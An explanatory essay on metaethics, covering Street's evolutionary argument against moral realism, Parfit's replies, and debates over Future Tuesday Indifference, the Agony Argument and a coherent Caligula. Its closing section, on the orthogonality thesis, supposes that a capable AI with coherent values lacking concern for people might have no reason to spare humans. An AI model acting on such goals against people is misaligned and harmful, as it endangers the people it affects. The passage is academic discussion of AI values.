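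Sepielli asks why ethics should be exempt from this demand. The demand can be met, because Street's own theory meets it and so does our account of perception. If we had no idea how eyesight could inform us about tables and chairs, we would trust our eyes less. Chappell's best answer is probably his comparison with induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. A consistent "counter-inductivist" would take each sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow. We can't show that we are more reliable than this person without relying on induction, yet few of us trust induction any less for that. So there is at least one other subject on which we don't insist on a constitutive explanation. But we could hardly plan anything without induction, whereas we could give up realism about reasons and, if Street is right, go on caring about the same things.

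Chappell also distinguishes two kinds of luck. Luck is a reason to distrust my answer if I guessed it, but not if I was lucky to have good teachers and then worked it out. He thinks realists are lucky only in the second way, and should be grateful that evolution didn't give them a worse psychology. This helps a realist whose psychology is in fact good, but the pain-loving creatures would feel grateful for theirs too, so feeling grateful doesn't show that one's psychology is good.

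Chappell claims that constructivism, Street's view, contradicts itself. Suppose Carl's values fit together perfectly and imply that he ought to torture people for fun. Constructivism implies that he ought to do so. Dora is a realist who believes that she ought not to torture people for fun, even if she came to have Carl's values. If her belief survives scrutiny from her own standpoint, constructivism implies that it is true. But constructivism also implies that if she had Carl's values, she ought to torture people for fun. To avoid the contradiction, Street has to say that beliefs like Dora's can't survive scrutiny from anyone's standpoint. Chappell notes that Street accepts this, but he thinks he has shown that such beliefs can survive, because realism is coherent.

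Street could reply that Dora has missed a fact about what reasons are. Dora's belief is about the reasons of a person with Carl's values, and those reasons depend on that person's values, whatever Dora thinks. This reply works if a theory of what reasons are is not a claim about what anyone has reason to do. If it is such a claim, Street needs it to hold from every standpoint, including that of a realist who has heard all her arguments and coherently rejects them. Chappell hasn't proved a contradiction, but he has shown that her theory commits her to strong claims.

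### Beliefs about evidence and equality

Parfit returned to evolution in Volume Three, where one of his replies is that Street's argument would undermine the beliefs about evidence on which it relies. To treat fossils as evidence for evolution is to treat them as a reason to believe in it. If selection has made our beliefs about reasons untrustworthy, we can't trust our belief that we have reason to accept evolution, so the argument can't start from evolution. A philosophy course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes a common response of this kind, according to which antirealism about reasons for belief is "crazy talk".

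Street is willing to accept that her argument extends to reasons for belief. She set these reasons aside in 2006, but said in a note that she thought the dilemma applied to them too. According to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), she later argued that realism about them is also false. If she is right, her argument doesn't defeat itself, because it casts doubt on our evidence for evolution only if we are realists about evidence. An antirealist can still trust the fossil evidence. But on this view, what counts as good evidence ultimately depends on the attitudes of believers, which many people will find harder to accept than the same view about reasons to stop smoking.

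Parfit might instead say that we can explain why we are reliable about evidence. People who saw fresh tracks and concluded that a lion was near did better than those who concluded the opposite, because there usually was a lion. The truth of their belief helps to explain why it was useful, but it is a truth about a lion. It is much harder to see how people who believed that strangers' suffering matters could have done better because their belief was true.

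Parfit's other reply is that some normative beliefs were not advantageous, such as the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. People who acted on this belief would sometimes help strangers in ways that left their own children worse off, which selection tends to disfavour. If selection didn't favour the belief, perhaps people came to hold it by seeing that it is true.

The belief in equality could also be a by-product of selection. Selection gave our ancestors concern for relatives and for people who might return a favour, as well as a general ability to reason, which is useful for almost everything. Someone with both may ask why a neighbour's child matters when a stranger's doesn't, and find no difference that seems relevant. We presumably acquired the ability to do calculus in a similar way, since calculus didn't help our ancestors reproduce. A by-product can be true, as calculus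 shows. But this explanation doesn't require the belief in equality to be true, so Parfit's example doesn't show that anyone has detected an attitude-independent reason.

In their chapter of Singer's collection, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Parfit while responding to a problem raised by Sidgwick, who could find no grounds for ranking impartial moral reasons above reasons of self-interest. According to Sepielli, they argue that evolution debunks reasons of self-interest but not impartial ones, because we can grasp impartial moral truths through a general faculty of reason that was itself advantageous. Sepielli objects that they say too little about how this faculty gives us access to moral truths.

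But reasoning needs premises. If I start from the belief that my own suffering matters and notice that yours is no different, I can conclude that yours matters too. If evolution discredits my starting point, though, it also removes my support for the conclusion. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to say that reason shows us directly that suffering matters, whoever is suffering. Perhaps it does, but Street was asking realists to explain that ability.

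### Williamson's answer

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks Street's argument fails for reasons of logic. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he treats two facts as the same if neither could hold without the other. Suppose torturing for fun is necessarily wrong. It is also necessary that 7 is prime, so by this standard the two are the same fact, which Williamson calls "strange, but true". Nobody thinks that whether 7 is prime depends on our attitudes. So at least one fact about value is attitude-independent, and realism as Street defined it is true. Street could try to exclude this case by defining "evaluative" more narrowly, but Williamson thinks that would rule out realism by definition.

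Parfit couldn't easily use this argument, because he held that properties in his thin sense can differ even when nothing could have one without the other. The argument also assumes that torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, and Street would ask how creatures with our history came to know that. Williamson sets aside questions about knowledge on the grounds that Street doesn't focus on them. This is a surprising reading, since most of her dilemma is about whether evolved creatures could have got these truths right.

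Williamson's second argument is about how words get their meanings. Street had considered the view that our actual values fix what "good" refers to, as the liquid in our rivers fixes what "water" refers to. On this view, what we now call good would still have been good even if we had valued other things. She denied that this is realism, because a community with different values would use "good" for something else and neither community would be making a mistake. Williamson replies that the same is true of "water". People on a planet whose rivers held a different liquid would use "water" for that liquid, but whether water is H2O still doesn't depend on our surroundings. He also imagines a leopard chasing an impala. The catch would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala, whatever either animal thinks. He calls such values parochial, meaning of only local interest.

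Dogramaci makes a related point, that the lottery analogy works only if creatures with other values really disagree with us. If evolution had led us to call infanticide "laudable", we might have meant something different by the word and spoken truly. Most of the tickets could then be winning ones. But this would be a poor result for Parfit, who wanted to say that someone who coherently values cruelty is mistaken. Williamson repeats this answer in the 2025 book *Good as Usual*, but it also leaves a practical conflict. We might be required, in our sense, to kill one person to save five, but forbidden to in another community's sense. Clarke-Doane, discussing the book, therefore denies that such truths settle what to do.

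Williamson doesn't think we are stuck with parochial values. Physicists started with a picture of the world that reflected their own place in it and worked towards laws that hold everywhere. Moral thinkers may be able to remove their bias towards themselves, their families and their species in a similar way, and he sees nothing in evolution that particularly limits this. But physicists could do experiments, and the results often contradicted their views. Street thinks we have only our other values and the non-normative facts to go on when we correct our values, and a realist who relies on the comparison with physics needs to say what could do the job of experiments.

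## Whether a coherent agent with terrible aims makes a mistake

Parfit's strongest support for attitude-independent reasons comes from imagined people who seem to have reasons they don't care about. His Agony Argument starts from one of them. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, notes that of Parfit's three arguments against desire-based theories of reasons, this is the only one he called "decisive". It runs as follows:

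1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. If all our reasons rest on our present desires, or on those we would have now after ideal deliberation, someone could lack any such reason.
3. So our reasons don't all rest on those desires.

The argument is valid, and few people would want to deny its first premise. Older objections to desire-based theories relied on the claim that everyone has a reason to be moral, which many defenders of those theories willingly rejected. It is much harder to deny that someone has a reason to avoid agony next week.

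Parfit agrees that nobody could be in agony without wanting it to stop, which may make the second premise look false. He thinks pain is bad because we dislike the sensation, and that we have no reasons to like or dislike sensations. But we can only dislike a sensation while we are having it. I may know that I will hate next week's operation when it comes and still not care about it now, even after thinking it through. On a theory that counts only my present desires, I then have no reason to ask for an anaesthetic. Street's theory has the same result if nothing else I value gives me a reason to care about next week.

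### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known example of such a person comes from *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares equally about how he will feel on every future day except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would always choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. So on Sunday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, though he could have had a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows he will regret this, but he doesn't care about the regret.

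Parfit thought it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. Michael Smith argued that a desire-based theory can agree. He said that the man draws an arbitrary line between Tuesdays and other days, and that ideal deliberation would remove it because his desires would be more coherent and unified without it. Parfit replied that a line between two things is arbitrary only if nothing about them gives us a reason to treat them differently. To criticise the man for caring about Tuesdays, but not for caring about how much a pain hurts, we have to say that we have a reason to prefer a pain because it is milder, but not because it falls on a Tuesday. Those are claims about what is worth wanting, and Parfit thought desire-based theories couldn't make them.

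Smith could perhaps explain coherence more formally, as having desires with fewer exceptions. But Chappell points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that the man could also remove the exception by becoming indifferent to agony on every future day. He would then be more consistent but no more sensible, so coherence alone doesn't give Parfit the answer he wants.

### Street's defence of eccentrics

Street defended ideally coherent eccentrics in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). These are imagined agents with bizarre or cruel aims who make no error of fact or logic and whose values all fit together. She argues that when we imagine in vivid detail a man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays, he is not so obviously irrational.

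Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street fills in the story. Suppose the man's indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins. He then works against himself, plotting on Monday to get onto the operating table and trying on Tuesday to escape. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week, and we may be disturbed partly because one of them makes the other suffer.

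Alternatively, suppose his indifference lasts through Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that some strange evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain with detachment, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. It seems quite reasonable for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy seems reasonable only because pain is less bad for him on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, we have to keep the experience the same. So Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that can make him believe Tuesday is Wednesday, so that he doesn't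 detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

Street could answer that a man who chooses Tuesday will be desperate for the pain to stop when it comes, so he is again in conflict with himself. While he is suffering, he has every reason to object to the choice he made on Sunday. That explains some of what seems wrong. But Parfit says that the man already had a reason on Sunday to choose Wednesday, and on Street's theory he had none unless something else he valued gave him one. Most people will probably agree with Parfit. Street can attribute their reaction to evolution, but she still has to accept a conclusion they find hard to believe.

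### Sobel's reply to the Agony Argument

Sobel accepts that everyone has reason to avoid future agony, and thinks desire-based theories can explain why. They can adopt what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, which says that if I will later have a reason to get something, I have a reason now to help make sure I get it then. The Tuesday man will want his agony to stop, so he will have a reason to escape it. By this principle, he already has a reason on Sunday to choose Wednesday.

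Parfit thought that nobody who bases reasons on desires could make such a demand. Sobel replies that the principle requires people to take account of whatever they will want, much as the rule about means and ends requires them to pursue whatever they want now. It doesn't specify what is worth wanting. Desire-based theories have always allowed formal requirements, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If accepting the principle means giving up the label "subjectivism", Sobel would give it up, because all our reasons would still come from concerns we had no reason to have.

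The principle seems to imply that if I know I will become vicious and want to torture people, I have a reason now to help my later self do it. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. Chappell adds that the principle gives us at most a reason to act to avoid agony, whereas Parfit claimed that we also have a reason to want to avoid it. And if desires give us reasons simply because we have them, a desire to be in agony, without enjoying it at all, would give us just as strong a reason as an equally strong desire to avoid it.

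Street would have trouble using Sobel's principle without becoming a realist. She can't easily make it part of what valuing is, as she does with the rule about means and ends, because the Tuesday man clearly values things while ignoring what he will want on Tuesday. So Sobel may have rescued other desire-based theories but not hers. His principle also connects a person's reasons only with that person's own future desires, so it gives a torturer no reason to care about his victims.

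### Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make others suffer. Street thinks such a person is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on her view he would have reasons to torture people for fun. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, says these reasons could be conclusive. If so, Caligula makes no mistake about his own reasons when he tortures someone.

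This sounds less strange when we think about how unlike us he would have to be. A real tyrant probably wants to be admired, fears assassins, and has friends he would spare. Any of these concerns might give him a reason to stop. The ideally coherent Caligula has no concern that would count against torture, and nothing we could tell him about his victims would change that. When we feel sure that he has a reason to stop, we may be picturing someone more like ourselves. But even if we picture him correctly, we can still think that his victims' agony counts against what he is doing.

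Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, thinks reason rules out aims like Caligula's. She argues that when we choose our ends, we treat them as valuable because we have chosen them, so we must value our own capacity for rational choice. Consistency then requires us to value this capacity in everyone else. Critics reply that what makes it possible for things to have value need not itself be valuable, just as what makes a joke funny need not be funny. If they are right, Caligula can value his cruel projects without valuing his capacity to choose them.

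Street therefore accepts that what matters is contingent. People have similar reasons because of what she calls "a shared human nature", which could have been different. She compares moral commitments to love. Most people know that they might never have met the person they love, and they don't love that person any less for it. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to drive us is different from its authority. Caligula's love of cruelty might drive him just as hard. The comparison shows that we can care wholeheartedly about something while knowing that we might not have cared about it, but not that Caligula ought to care about it too.

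On Street's theory, we still have reasons to rescue Caligula's victims and lock him up, because we care about the victims, and these reasons don't depend on his values. We can also call him cruel and mean it as a condemnation, but we can't truly say that he has overlooked a reason of his own to stop. Parfit can say that, and would compare Caligula to someone who ignores the evidence for a belief. Street and Parfit could agree about how to treat Caligula while disagreeing about whether he has made a mistake.

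### Recognising oneself in others

In later work, Street has looked for a different sense in which people like Caligula might be mistaken. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”* describes a talk in which she imagined a hiker, Victoria, with a broken leg. Karyn wants to help her, Serena walks away, and Sadie is amused and wants to make the pain worse. Realists think Serena and Sadie have failed to see how they should live. Mackie found it absurd that a truth could be independent of us and yet get us to act.

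Street borrowed an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket to find whoever is making the mess, then realises he is making it himself. His motives change at once. Street suggested that Sadie could make a similar discovery. In meditation, people can come to regard their bodies, thoughts and pains as objects of awareness, and to think of themselves as the awareness. Since Victoria is aware too, Sadie might come to see herself as located in Victoria as much as in Sadie. She would have seen that there was no difference where she thought there was one, without detecting an extra property of value.

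According to the University of Kansas abstract for another of Street's lectures, *On Recognizing Oneself in Others*, she wants to show that people who fail to treat others as equal in value are making the same general sort of mistake as someone who mistakes her own reflection for a stranger.

This fits her constructivism better than it may seem to. The shopper cleans up because he already cares about not making a mess, and Sadie would stop because she already cares about herself. Neither needs an attitude-independent reason. But it is hard to believe that Sadie is Victoria just because both are aware, any more than two lamps are the same lamp because both are lit. Street also compared our two ways of seeing ourselves to a drawing that looks like a young woman or an old one, depending on where we focus. If both ways of seeing ourselves are legitimate, as with the drawing, it isn't clear why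 Sadie is mistaken to keep to the everyday one. Even if Street is right, a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible, including his own, would have no reason to stop.

### Having a reason and being moved by it

Parfit thinks Sadie has a reason to help Victoria. He also thinks that people can recognise such truths by reflection, though some may be unable to respond to them. In Volume Three he concedes that some people are unmoved. Bernard Williams and Simon Blackburn had objected that no reasons necessarily influence everyone. Parfit answered that it can matter greatly whether people act wrongly, even if the wrongness of their acts has no effect on them. This answers Mackie's complaint, since Parfit doesn't claim that truths about reasons have the power to make anyone act. But it also means that Sadie might come to agree with him and still hurt Victoria.

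On Street's view, it is harder for Sadie to have a reason that she can't recognise or that doesn't motivate her. She has a reason only if it follows from her own values and the facts, so in principle she could work it out. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, notes that Street also thinks normative judgements are "by their nature motivating". If Sadie sincerely judged that she had a reason to help, she would already feel some pull towards helping. The drawback of Street's view is that Sadie may have no reason to help.

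Clarke-Doane separates motivation from deliberation. In the earlier example, our "ought" requires killing one person to save five, while the other community's rival notion, "ought-twin", forbids it. Someone who knew everything she ought to do and everything she ought-twin to do would still have to decide which to follow. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. She may feel strongly moved to follow one of them and still not have settled which to follow.

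One reply is that "ought" might pick out a more fundamental feature of reality than "ought-twin" does. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. If the foods that one community calls "tasty" all contained a certain chemical element, their word would pick out a more fundamental property than ours, but we wouldn't conclude that they had better taste in food.

Parfit would say that asking what to do is just asking what we have most reason to do. Clarke-Doane thinks this claim is either factual or practical. If it is factual, the other community can make a parallel claim about its own notion. If it is practical, it expresses a commitment, and that commitment settles what to do, which knowledge alone doesn't. Parfit could accept that making a decision is different from learning a fact, and still hold that the facts about reasons make some decisions mistaken. That would be enough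 for his claim about Caligula. On this view, though, Caligula could learn the truth about his reasons and still have to decide what to do.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need normative knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. Parfit could agree, because on his view the reason to help is that the child is drowning. But Street can say that someone who cares about the child has all they need to act.

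### Whether a capable AI would follow moral truths

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's example to argue against it. A fully rational hedonist would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and a vastly more intelligent AI might correct its goals in a similar way.

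A 2026 review of Volume Three finds that Parfit's realism doesn't support this hope, which requires that there are moral truths, that capable minds can discover them, and that discovering them makes those minds act. Parfit argues mainly that there are such truths. Since he thinks they have no effects, an ideal reasoner might explain all its evidence without considering them. An AI trained on human writing would at least come across moral ideas, but if some people can recognise a reason and remain unmoved, perhaps an AI could too.

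Street's theory seems to imply that an AI with values would have whatever reasons followed from them. Greater intelligence would help it work out those reasons. If its values were coherent and included no concern for people, it might have no more reason to spare us than Caligula has to spare his victims.
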